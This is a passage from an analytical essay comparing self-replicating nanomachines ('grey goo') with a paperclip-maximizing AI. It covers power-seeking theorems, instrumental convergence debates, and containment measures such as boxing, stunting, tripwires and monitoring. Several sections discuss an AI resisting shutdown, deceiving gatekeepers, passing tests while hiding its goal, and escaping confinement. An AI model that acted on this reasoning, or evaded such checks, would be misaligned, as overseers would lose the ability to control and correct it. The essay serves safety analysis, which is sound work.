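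Resources matter most here, and Bostrom thinks an AI would keep finding uses for them even if it lacked the desire for status that often leads people to accumulate wealth. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into faster computers, backups and defences, all of which help with almost any project. Once it could build a space probe that copies itself, acquiring much of the reachable universe would take about as much effort as the first successful launch. Even an AI that cared about only one planet could use the rest of the universe to calculate the best arrangement of that planet and to guard it.

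In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this outcome infrastructure profusion. An AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, and humanity loses the future it might have had. Most of the converted matter might be equipment, like the factories in Bostrom's 2003 paper, so we can infer little about how much the AI would use up from how modest its goal is.

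Bostrom adds a qualification that retellings usually omit. An AI may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways to gather and use resources, or if it faces rivals of similar power. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes an economic argument about such rivals. It argues that as paperclip production grows, each additional paperclip is worth less to the AI, while stopping production is worth more to everyone whose environment is disappearing. In a market where agents bid for and against each other's actions, the others would eventually outbid the AI. But a strict maximizer values its trillionth paperclip as much as its first, and a market restrains only those who can't take what they want by force. The argument gives good reason to doubt that such an AI would be unopposed, but it has little force if the AI does become unopposed.

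### Exactly one million paperclips

Suppose the programmers see the danger in "as many as possible" and ask for exactly one million. The AI makes them, counts them, and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. Its utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.999. The remaining 0.001 is the chance of a miscount, a defective clip or a faulty sensor.

It can reduce that chance by checking again and fixing any mistakes. Let each unit of resources spent on this cut the remaining doubt to a tenth. If resources cost the AI nothing, its expected utility after n units is

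U(n) = 1 − 0.001 × 0.1ⁿ

which rises with every unit and never reaches 1. If each unit carries a price c in the utility function, the formula becomes

U(n) = 1 − 0.001 × 0.1ⁿ − c × n

The table shows what each further unit adds, first with no price and then with a price of 0.00001.

| Unit | Certainty afterwards | Gain with no price | Gain at a price of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.00089 |
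| 2 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.00008 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000001 |
| 4 | 99.99999% | 0.0000009 | −0.0000091 |

If using more resources has no downside for the AI, each further check that it has met its goal helps less than the last but still helps. The AI values nothing else, so it has no better use for the resources and keeps checking. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI that wants only 32 paperclips, but notes that it would keep checking without limit only if doing so had no relevant downside. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) summarizes the version in *Superintelligence*, in which the AI keeps building computronium to better judge whether it has met its goal, and could use up everything that way.

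With the penalty, the AI stops after two units, because the penalty for a third would slightly exceed its benefit. At a penalty of 0.001, it wouldn't check at all. At one trillionth, it would stop after nine units, but only because checking is so effective. If n units only reduced the doubt to 0.001/(n + 1), the AI would stop after nine units at a penalty of 0.00001 and after more than 31,000 at one trillionth. Whoever sets the penalty has to guess how quickly checking would reduce the doubt of a machine much cleverer than they are.

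Asking for a fixed number of paperclips fails here because the AI can always do more to make sure it has reached that number. A penalty for using resources works because it gives the AI a reason to use less, but it covers only the resources that the programmers remembered to count. This doesn't settle whether limited goals are a good safety measure in general.

The example also assumes that any increase in the chance of success, however small, promotes the goal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal is. An AI that counted only substantial increases as progress would have stopped at a 99.9% chance of success.

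### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Making paperclips is one of countless possible goals, and mathematicians can ask what would be true of most of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They describe a world as a list of states, the actions available in each, and the chance of each action leading to each state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They then hold the world fixed and vary the reward function.

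In a simple example, an agent must either settle permanently in one of three rooms or be switched off permanently. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids it. The agent has no survival instinct. Avoiding being switched off is usually the best policy because three of the four outcomes leave the agent on.

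In general, for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its rewards favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the action that keeps fewer. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the share that favours keeping more options open in the original paper's shutdown example from at least half to at least three-quarters, and showed that this share can grow with the number of alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, they think that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

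Power in these theorems means how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. A room where the agent can choose between two places to settle has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards.

These results hold only under strict conditions. The world must have finitely many states, and the agent must see the current state and act perfectly. The larger set of options must contain a matching copy of the smaller one. For the main result about shutdown, the agent must also care only about its average reward over an unlimited future, and shutdown must be irreversible. Even then, more power isn't always better. Turner and colleagues built a small world in which the route to greater power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions,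 because it is a detour for the rest.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, without proving, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and it states that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. It also acknowledges that designers try to choose good reward functions, so not all ways of reshuffling rewards among outcomes are equally likely.

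### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to a step in Bostrom's definition. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because, for him, the effort and the risk of failure outweigh the value of the money. Similarly, resources might be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay the milk.

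To find out what rationality alone implies, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random, so that how much she wants one possible world is unrelated to how much she wants any other. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, he finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. In his example of three actions that differ in this respect, her chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. In longer sequences of decisions, she also tends to preserve her desires and to choose what gives her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to a forecast of catastrophe. Even the tendency to preserve desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies* in 2025,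 argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

The best reply to Gallow is that goals are very unlikely to be random in his sense. Sia, whose goals are random, might love a world with a trillion paperclips and hate the same world with one more. Goals that people give to machines, or that training might produce by accident, are usually about amounts of something, such as money, cures or correct answers, and they rank similar worlds similarly. For many such goals, extra resources help. But anyone who uses this reply can no longer claim to predict an AI's behaviour while knowing nothing about its goal.

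In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend part of the claim without knowing the agent's goal. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that it can produce. If one position allows everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

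But real choices are rarely so clear-cut. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. Which power is greater depends on the agent's goal. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first, which makes it certain of success. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9.

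Near-absolute power is different because it lets an agent bring about almost any outcome, which makes it useful for almost every goal. Tarsney expects convergence to be a good guide to behaviour when an AI has a real chance at such power, and a poor one in a crowded world where seeking it is risky. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a simpler result with the same limit. If gaining new options takes nothing from an agent and leaves its old options just as valuable, the best it can achieve never gets worse. But acquiring resources takes time and can provoke resistance. The results apply most nearly to an AI that can acquire resources easily because it is able enough and unopposed, so the formal work makes the premises about ability and opposition more important.

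### How much power, and at what price?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he thinks neither the usual informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. Money would help him reach his own goals, he notes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

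One of his objections to the theorems is that an AI already set on taking over would resist shutdown, so proving that an AI would resist doesn't show that it is set on taking over. He also replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method of counting, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. So either there is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

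Thorstad thinks reshuffling values is no better a guide. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would become a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most reshufflings would make him a criminal of some kind, but the number of possible crimes never made him more likely to become one. Because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random, he doesn't expect training to shuffle an AI's values at random either.

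This is a sound objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. It is much weaker against the paperclip argument, which starts from a particular goal and doesn't depend on counting goals. Dreamland has no paperclips, so a paperclip maximizer would have no use for it, however many states it had.

It is still an open question whether training could produce such a goal together with indifference to everything else. Thorstad doubts it, partly because language models already understand why people wouldn't want a goal pursued regardless of the consequences. But according to the orthogonality thesis, an AI can understand what people value without valuing it. The thesis is only about what is possible, so experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

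However, an AI may not be completely indifferent to people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, and may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Whether modest weight is enough to protect us depends on the rest of the AI's utility function. The Earth contains about 2 × 10²⁴ kg of iron, enough for 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of paperclips, plus 10¹⁵ if humanity survives. It would give up as much as a billion tonnes of paperclips to save us. But if it had to choose between humanity and the Earth's iron, it would take the planet apart, because the iron adds two trillion times more utility. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping".

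Now suppose each additional paperclip is worth less than the last, so that utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of paperclips, plus 100 if humanity survives. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so paperclips can never be worth more than about 80, and no quantity of them would justify certain extinction. The AI would still be dangerous. Going from 10¹² to 10²⁷ paperclips would gain it 15 points, so it would accept up to a 15% risk of killing everyone to get there.

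### Would a paperclip AI trust its own helpers?

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, takes the AI's goal as given and asks how it would become strong enough to take everything. He uses a model called a jungle economy, which has no law and lets anyone take the possessions of anyone weaker. The paperclip AI starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. It ends up with everything if each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, and if the AI can get started by obtaining something from the weakest people for free, perhaps through persuasion.

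Gans further assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI. It would use everything it seized to become stronger still, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI would face the same problem with the specialist that we face with the paperclip AI. Because it is superintelligent, it would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off.

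The weak point in Gans's argument is its assumption that self-improvement requires a helper with a different goal. Gans defends specialization because it is faster, which is plausible, but a specialist can have a narrow job without having a narrow final goal. Bostrom observed in 2003 that artificial minds are software and cost almost nothing to copy, so the paperclip AI could copy itself and set the copy to work on gaining power for the sake of paperclips. Both would have the same final goal, so there would be no control problem, which Gans defines as requiring a conflict of interests. His worry would apply only if the copy's goal might change as it grew stronger.

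A maximizer would also gamble on a helper it didn't fully trust. Suppose it can safely make 10¹² paperclips in its own factory, while a loyal helper would bring it all of the Earth's iron. Switching the helper on raises the expected number of paperclips if the chance of loyalty is better than 1 in 2 quadrillion. If the AI has time, it can do better still by waiting until it knows how to build a reliable helper. Gans's argument therefore gives more reason to expect the AI to delay than to expect it to show restraint.

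## How different are a replicator and an optimizer?

A paperclip maximizer that waits until it can build a trustworthy helper gives up paperclips now to have more later. Grey goo cannot do this, because nothing in it compares the present with the future. The table compares the two in their purest forms, as a replicator that only feeds and copies itself and an AI that only maximizes paperclips.

| | Grey goo | Paperclip maximizer |
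|---|---|---|
| End state | As many replicators as food, energy and cooling allow | As many paperclips as possible |
| What carries the process | Copies, all following the same instructions | A plan, which the AI revises as it learns |
| At an obstacle | Copies there stop or die, and copies elsewhere carry on | The AI looks for a way around it, or for another plan |
| Waiting and hiding | Only by a rule that a designer built in | Whenever it expects more paperclips as a result |
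| Changing its means | Only if a copying error happens to make a better machine | At any time, including giving up copying |
| What stops it | Lack of food or energy, overheating, or the loss of every copy within reach of food | Nothing left to convert, or someone destroying the AI or changing its goal |

The asphalt-eating replicator that Freitas worried about would stop where the road ends because it can't digest grass, even though the field beside it is full of carbon. A paperclip maximizer that ran out of iron ore would look for another way to make paperclips. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun imagines its machines considering whether they could fuse lighter elements into iron, as stars do.

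Replicators and optimizers also differ in how they avoid detection. Replicators that grow slowly enough to escape heat sensors do so because someone chose that rate for them. If defenders add sensors for exhaust gases, the replicators will keep releasing gas at the same rate. An AI could find out about the new sensors and change its behaviour.

The end products also differ. Every replicator helps to make more replicators, but a paperclip does nothing, so a maximizer has to decide when to stop building factories and start making paperclips. Grey goo doesn't face this decision because the replicators it produces are also its factories.

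### Is grey goo an optimizer?

Grey goo optimizes under two of the best-known proposed definitions of optimization, though people who call it mindless may assume that it doesn't. Finding a definition is still a core research problem, according to *Defining optimization*.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) calls a whole physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move from any of a broad set of starting arrangements (its "basin of attraction") to a much smaller set of target arrangements, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if you knock it sideways. Billiard balls in motion don't, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

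Another of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly moves x a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If you change the guess to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. If you change it to 100, the guesses grow without limit at the step size he uses, because 100 lies outside the basin.

For grey goo, the basin contains every arrangement of the living world that includes at least one working replicator within reach of food, and the target is a biosphere made of replicators and waste. The system recovers quickly from disturbances. Destroying 99.9% of the machines sets them back ten doublings, or about 17 minutes at Freitas's replication time of 100 seconds, as long as food and cooling last. Grey goo therefore easily qualifies as an optimizing system, and it is far more robust than the ball.

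Flint's closest example to grey goo is a tree, which can grow back after someone cuts it down at the base. He calls a system dualistic if one part optimizes another, as when a robot moves a vase. A tree isn't dualistic, and neither is grey goo, whose machines do the building and are also what gets built. The paperclip maximizer resembles the robot, at least at first.

Flint also considers retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change could give a system a different target while leaving it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the vase to another place, but you would have to edit the genes in all of a tree's cells at once to change the shape of its leaves. Grey goo that has already spread is like the tree, because a change to one machine affects only that machine's descendants. If someone replaced the maximizer's rule for counting paperclips with one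 for counting staples, its knowledge of mining, physics and people would be just as useful for the new goal.

This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a replicator can be retargeted too. Editing the first replicator's instructions before release would change every copy, and Drexler's assembler was supposed to build whatever its tape specified. A maximizer, meanwhile, might be hard to retarget if training had spread its goal through billions of numbers, leaving no single line of code to edit. But a replicator's instructions must always include making more replicators, while a maximizer's goal can be about anything.

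Yudkowsky's definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the result. You rank all the possible outcomes by how well they satisfy some preference, then find what share of them are at least as good as the one that came about. The smaller the share, the more optimization there has been:

bits of optimization = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose an orchard has 20 patches, and by chance alone each would be equally likely to fill with replicators or stay clear. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible outcomes has replicators in all 20 patches, so a full orchard scores 20 bits. If one patch stays clear, 21 outcomes are at least as full, and the score drops to 15.6 bits. An AI that fills the same patches with paperclips gets the same scores, so the measure can't be used to distinguish the two.

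The fifty-fifty chance in this example is invented, and the measure always needs an assumption like this. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it's unclear what a number of "random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the assumption explicit by starting from a default, which is what we'd expect if nobody acted. If the replicator is already loose in the default, we'd expect a full orchard, so the score is close to zero. The same goes for an AI that is already running.

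### What is left of the difference

Yudkowsky's remarks on his measure separate the two cases better than the number of bits does. He points out that we don't need to say a coin wants to come up heads, even if it always does. Talk of optimization is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps toward it. We can predict the steps with grey goo, because Freitas's growth equation gives the mass of machines at each moment until heat or food limits growth. With a maximizer much cleverer than us, we might be confident that it would make a great many paperclips but have no idea how. Yudkowsky adds that whether the steps are predictable depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict people as if they were machinery.

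He also notes that Deep Blue's programmers built it in a single effort, while the machine had to work out each game of chess separately. The designers of grey goo solve the problems of digestion, movement and copying once, and the machines only repeat the solutions. A maximizer keeps solving new problems, including ones its designers never thought of.

A review posted with Flint's essay calls this missing ability learning, and describes agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer warns that if we leave learning out and speak only of "optimization risks", we will have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. Grey goo is in the same category as pandemics because it optimizes without learning.

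Unlike a replicator, the maximizer has search, foresight, and a goal that someone could in principle replace. Search means comparing possible actions before taking any of them. Evolution also searches, but variants are tested only by being produced, and most fail. Foresight lets the maximizer accept a loss for a later gain. Suppose its factory makes a million paperclips a day, and closing it for 30 days would double its output afterwards. Both plans would yield the same total after 60 days, and closing the factory would yield more from then on. A replicator also builds capacity first, but only because its instructions contain nothing else.

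### Does a world-eating replicator need a mind?

Some people argue that any replicator able to consume the world would need these abilities too. It would have to find energy, move around, identify nearby elements, dig them out, refine them, make parts, assemble them and decide what to do next. Simple machines would break down when conditions changed, or people would collect them for scrap. To take resources from a society defending them, the machines would have to outsmart it. On this view, grey goo is a less plausible version of the AI problem, and whatever solves one will solve the other.

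The same people expect the machines to evolve intelligence if designers don't build it in. A machine might have instructions to move one kilometre west, make a copy of itself and repeat. If a cosmic ray deletes the "k" in "km", its descendants will copy themselves every metre, a thousand times as densely. Enough such accidents, over a long enough time, might produce machines as clever as we are.

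Critics reply that a replicator doesn't have to consume everything to be deadly. One that needed only carbon dioxide and water could spread like an airborne mould and remove so much carbon dioxide that the planet froze. Another might look like an ant, copy itself in an hour from wood, plastic or flesh, and settle in dark corners where nobody would find it. Computer viruses spread without any intelligence, because the people who wrote them did the thinking beforehand. Engineers could also prevent a replicator from evolving by encrypting its instructions, so that a single error would make all of them unreadable.

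Defenders of the argument concede that replicators without intelligence could be catastrophic, but doubt that they could kill everyone. The critics answer that people might have only a few days to respond. The critics are right that the designer can supply all the intelligence and may be dead by the time the machines spread. But a replicator can't respond to a defence that its designer didn't foresee, so how far it spreads depends heavily on what people do to stop it.

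In the deliberate attack that Freitas describes, the designer has foreseen a lot. The replicators first enter a Build phase, in which they spread out near their target and copy themselves as stealthily as they can. Once there are enough of them, they enter the Destroy phase, in which they stop copying and only do damage. The timing of this switch matters a great deal because a smaller number of robots kills more slowly. Forty grams of them, or about five trillion machines, could kill a person in one second, whereas a single milligram would need some 60 years.

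An instruction to count generations and switch after the 43rd would produce the same behaviour as the Build phase, which might look like patience from outside. After 43 doublings, one machine becomes more than five trillion. Many bacteria make a similar switch without counting. They release a chemical signal and change their behaviour once its concentration is high enough, which happens only when many of them are present.

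Only the human attackers have a goal and a plan, and the machines are their tools. If the attackers keep sending new instructions as the defence develops, people and machines together behave like an optimizer, though one that can revise its plans only as fast as people can.

### When the maximizer copies itself

*Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017, gives the player this kind of tool. In *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, Schmalzer (2019) explains that the player takes the role of an AI tasked with producing paperclips. At first, each click makes one paperclip. *2017: Universal Paperclips* describes how, much later, the player sends out self-replicating probes to convert the rest of the universe. Probes with more trust and independence work better, but more of them undergo "value drift", turn against the mission and attack the others.

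At one point in a game, with less than 0.01% of the universe explored, the player has launched 2,385 probes, which have produced 77.6 octillion descendants (an octillion is 10²⁷). Accidents have destroyed 8.8 octillion and combat 1.16 octillion. Another 5.9 octillion, about one in thirteen, have drifted. Lantz chose the rules, so these numbers are not evidence of how often real probes would drift. But the choice he gives the player is realistic, because light takes years to travel between stars and distant probes have to make their own decisions.

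Arun thinks natural selection would take over unless a central authority kept enforcing the goal. A machine that put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips would leave more descendants. Another might save material by making smaller paperclips. In time, paperclip-making could become a leftover trait that persists for a while after it stops helping the machines. With a central controller, he expects something more like a body, whose parts cooperate but sometimes turn cancerous. Some rogue machines would survive where destroying them would take more resources than tolerating them. A maximizer's copies could thus end up doing nothing but replicating, which would be grey goo on a larger scale.

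How likely this is depends on numbers. Yudkowsky had complained in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that people treat evolution as something that happens automatically wherever things compete and pass on their characteristics. A later summary of the post explains his objection through Price's equation, a general formula for selection. When copies inherit a trait exactly, it reads

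Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where Δz is the change in the average of a trait z over one generation, w is the number of copies that each individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly the trait and the number of copies go together. Powerful selection needs large differences in both, a strong link between them, and many generations in which the link persists and new variation keeps appearing.

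Suppose one probe in a million is a rogue, and rogues leave 1% more copies than loyal probes in each generation. Rogues would take about 1,400 generations to become half of the population. But if the population started from a one-tonne probe and doubled each generation, it would match the mass of all the atoms in the observable universe after about 167 generations, when there would be only about five rogues per million. If rogues instead left twice as many copies as loyal probes, they would be half of the population after 20 generations.

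Rogues would have little chance of such an advantage while a competent maximizer was expanding, because its loyal probes would put everything into growth and leave the paperclips until later. A rogue would save nothing by not making paperclips. The danger would come when the loyal probes stopped copying themselves and started turning matter, including themselves, into paperclips. Even five rogues per million probes would be a lot at that stage. In the comments on *the last paperclip*, a short story on LessWrong, one reader expected selection to begin then, because probes that put survival first would destroy the rest.

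Another reader replied that evolution often stalls. The universe might be full of paperclips after a few generations, distance might keep the probes from competing, or error correction might leave too little variation to select from. Researchers who try to evolve programs on computers regularly see novelty disappear for good.

Error correction takes little computation. If each probe compares its instructions with a 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the original, a random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing. Even if every copy in a population of 10⁵⁰ probes had an error, the chance that any of them passed would be about one in 10²⁷, so random mutation would practically never create a rogue.

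A checksum doesn't help with changes that the probes make on purpose. A probe that learns from experience, or designs a better successor, produces something that differs from the original. It has to judge whether the new version still has the same goal, and it may judge wrongly. Gans's doubt about whether an AI could trust its helpers is strongest in this case. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, explore the hypothesis that an AI which starts out with the right goals will generally lose them after enough modifications, even if each modification has to pass a fixed but unreliable test of those goals. They don't think this always holds. They write about AI that people build, but a paperclip maximizer would face the same difficulty in improving its probes. It could avoid the problem by forbidding all changes, but then the probes couldn't adapt to what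 they find.

### Selection with no maximizer at all

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people could lose control of their future even if no one builds a single all-powerful AI. He expects companies and governments to adapt many AI systems to their own purposes. Natural selection requires variation, resemblance between successive generations, and variants that spread at different rates. AI systems can easily meet all three conditions. They don't have to reproduce, because companies can copy a rival's successful design, much as Google Chrome's competitors imitated it.

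Hendrycks expects selection to favour what he calls selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own traits at the expense of others. This behaviour doesn't require any intentions. Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, and another instructs its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives a less obvious example. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs counts as selfish, because it reduces human control.

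Yudkowsky's point about evolution, made 16 years earlier, applies here too. Meeting the three conditions shows that there will be some selection, but not how strong it will be or what it will favour. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. But a million identical copies add no variation for selection to act on, and an advantage in one year's market may be a handicap in the next. People also do much of the selecting, much as a farmer gets calmer cattle by breeding only from calm bulls. Companies decide which systems to copy, and courts can penalise lawbreaking.

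This weakens the claim that selection will generally favour selfish AI, but Hendrycks still has a serious argument about what people are able to select. He accepts that being useful would help an AI spread, and adds that only appearing useful would help too. A farmer can see whether a bull is calm, but a company that buys an AI to run its finances may not be able to tell whether the AI is honest or just good at passing audits. If the company can't tell, it will order more copies in either case.

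## Which defenses against replicators also work against an optimizer?

Even a dangerous replicator can't deceive an auditor. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected simple replicators to be fairly easy to contain because they "will have no intelligence". He worried more about theft and deliberate abuse, where designers face intelligent opponents. A paperclip maximizer would be an intelligent opponent inside the container, and it could study the barriers before trying to escape. Barriers that prevent accidental escape may therefore fail to hold it.

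### Limits built into the machine

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, drew up safety guidelines for the field in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, list the main rules. No artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, designers can make a replicator depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, have it take its instructions from a transmitter, and set a date on which it stops working. They can also encrypt its blueprint to keep it from evolving. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them with experience, as biologists had relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA.

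A copy counter is a limit of the same kind. Suppose it stops a replicator after 20 generations. One machine then produces about a million, which together weigh two billionths of a gram at Freitas's minimum size. If one copy in a billion has a broken counter, the chance of a runaway is about 0.1%. With a limit of 40 generations, there are about a trillion machines, which still weigh only two milligrams, and about a thousand have broken counters. A careful engineer would therefore add a second limit, such as the vitamin. If that also fails in one copy in a billion, and the failures are independent, both limits fail in one copy in 10¹⁸. The chance of a runaway among a trillion machines drops to about one in a million.

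An engineer can multiply the failure probabilities of a replicator's counter and its vitamin dependence because the failures are accidents. A planner that has a reason to disable the counter has the same reason to obtain the vitamin, so the two probabilities can no longer be multiplied. Adding more limits still gives the planner more work to do, but the engineer can't calculate how much safety each one adds.

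AI does depend on computer chips and electric power, which no forest contains. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, thought the book had given too little attention to simply pulling the plug, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". *Superintelligence 13*, notes and comments from an online reading group on the book, quotes this alongside Bostrom's more elaborate methods. But dependence on a vitamin protects us only if nobody supplies the vitamin outside the laboratory, and people make and sell chips and power nearly everywhere. An AI with money or a persuasive manner could obtain both. One commenter in the reading group expected that stopping a hostile AI would take days of worldwide blackout and kill millions of people. The commenter didn't show how they reached that estimate, but the difficulty is real because we depend on chips and power too.

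The broadcast architecture has a similar weakness. Its replicators carry no plans of their own and stop building when the central computer stops sending instructions. Freitas counts this among the "inherently safe" designs, but it is safe only as long as someone trustworthy controls the computer. An optimizer that took over the computer would have replicators that couldn't drift from its orders, which is what a paperclip maximizer would want from its probes.

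Of the defenses against replicators, preventing evolution loses the most effectiveness against a machine that can plan. A replicator that copies itself without errors can never do anything its designer didn't build in, but a planner can do something new without any change to its program. Freezing an AI's program might be worthwhile because it would prevent the AI from rewriting itself, but the AI could still think of a way to escape.

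Bostrom's closest equivalent to these limits is "stunting", which means giving an AI slow hardware, little memory or little information. According to IEET, a website on the ethics of new technology, he thinks too much stunting leaves an ordinary dumb program, while too little leaves an AI that can overcome its handicap. Restricting information may also fail, because an AI that knew only about peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about the world from what chemists had chosen to record. A replicator in a factory doesn't need to digest beetles, so its designers lose nothing by leaving that ability out, but leaving out an advanced AI's ability to plan would remove most of what people want from it.

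### Isolation

Sealing replicators in a factory is practical because they never need to leave. Freitas and Merkle give the example of medical robots that work inside the body. The replicating machinery can stay in the factory and make robots that can't replicate, which are simpler and better at their job. Only the finished robots leave, and someone can inspect them.

An isolated AI produces only information, which has no value unless someone acts on it. Bostrom distinguishes physical boxes, which deprive the AI of robot arms and radio links, from informational ones, which restrict what it can read and say. At the extreme, people would type questions and the AI would answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit, but at a thousand answers a day the AI would send out about 45 kilobytes in a year, as much as a fairly long short story. People could tighten the box by asking less, but they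 would also get less from the AI.

An AI's gatekeepers are also part of its box. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that we can't expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time", because it might trick its gatekeepers. He still thinks isolation could be useful in the early stages of development. That seems right, since the trickery argument depends on the AI being much better at persuading than the gatekeepers are at refusing, and an AI has to pass through weaker stages first.

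Boxing an AI also does nothing to restrain other laboratories. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing and stunting to slowing down research, because they gain time during which someone less careful may build an AI without these restrictions. The notes add that this may be too gloomy, because a confined AI might be useful enough to help people reach a safer position. A political scientist in the discussion objected to how often the other commenters wrote "we". Rival governments, and rival agencies within one government, would each decide how much confinement to accept, and some would accept less than others.

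### Watching for trouble

Freitas recommends using satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface in infrared for artificial hot spots, because no replicator can convert matter without producing heat. Heat can reveal even replicators on the sea floor. If they fed on methane there and warmed the bottom 100 metres of water by one degree, instruments available in 2000 could have detected the change. He calculates that the machines would cause this much warming when they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total and had used less than a billionth of the carbon in the ocean.

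Computing also produces heat, so power consumption could help people find a large hidden computing centre. It wouldn't show what the computers were doing, since a centre that designs vaccines might use as much electricity as one that plans a takeover. This is a problem with an optimizer because the danger is in its purpose, not in the amount of activity as it is with a replicator.

Bostrom therefore suggests several kinds of "tripwires", which would shut a project down if the AI crossed them. One kind detects behaviour, such as an attempt to communicate with the outside. Another detects ability, such as unexpectedly fast improvement at some skill. A third detects suspicious changes inside the AI, for example in how it represents its final goal. This third kind has no counterpart among defences against grey goo. It could be the most valuable because it checks the AI's purpose directly, though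 its value depends on whether people can interpret what they find.

Tests of behaviour work only if the system acts the same way when nobody is testing it. You can put a replicator in a dish with some leaves to see whether it eats them, and it won't hide its behaviour. An AI that understood it was being tested could have a reason to pass whatever its goal was. Bostrom also worries that developers may lose patience with a tripwire that keeps stopping their work. The owners of a profitable replicator might do the same, so this problem doesn't depend on whether the machine can plan.

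### Active shields

A shield of defensive robots needs to be less massive than its enemy, provided that it works quickly. Freitas gives the condition for holding a population of replicators steady as

M(defenders) = (time to destroy one replicator / replication time) × M(replicators)

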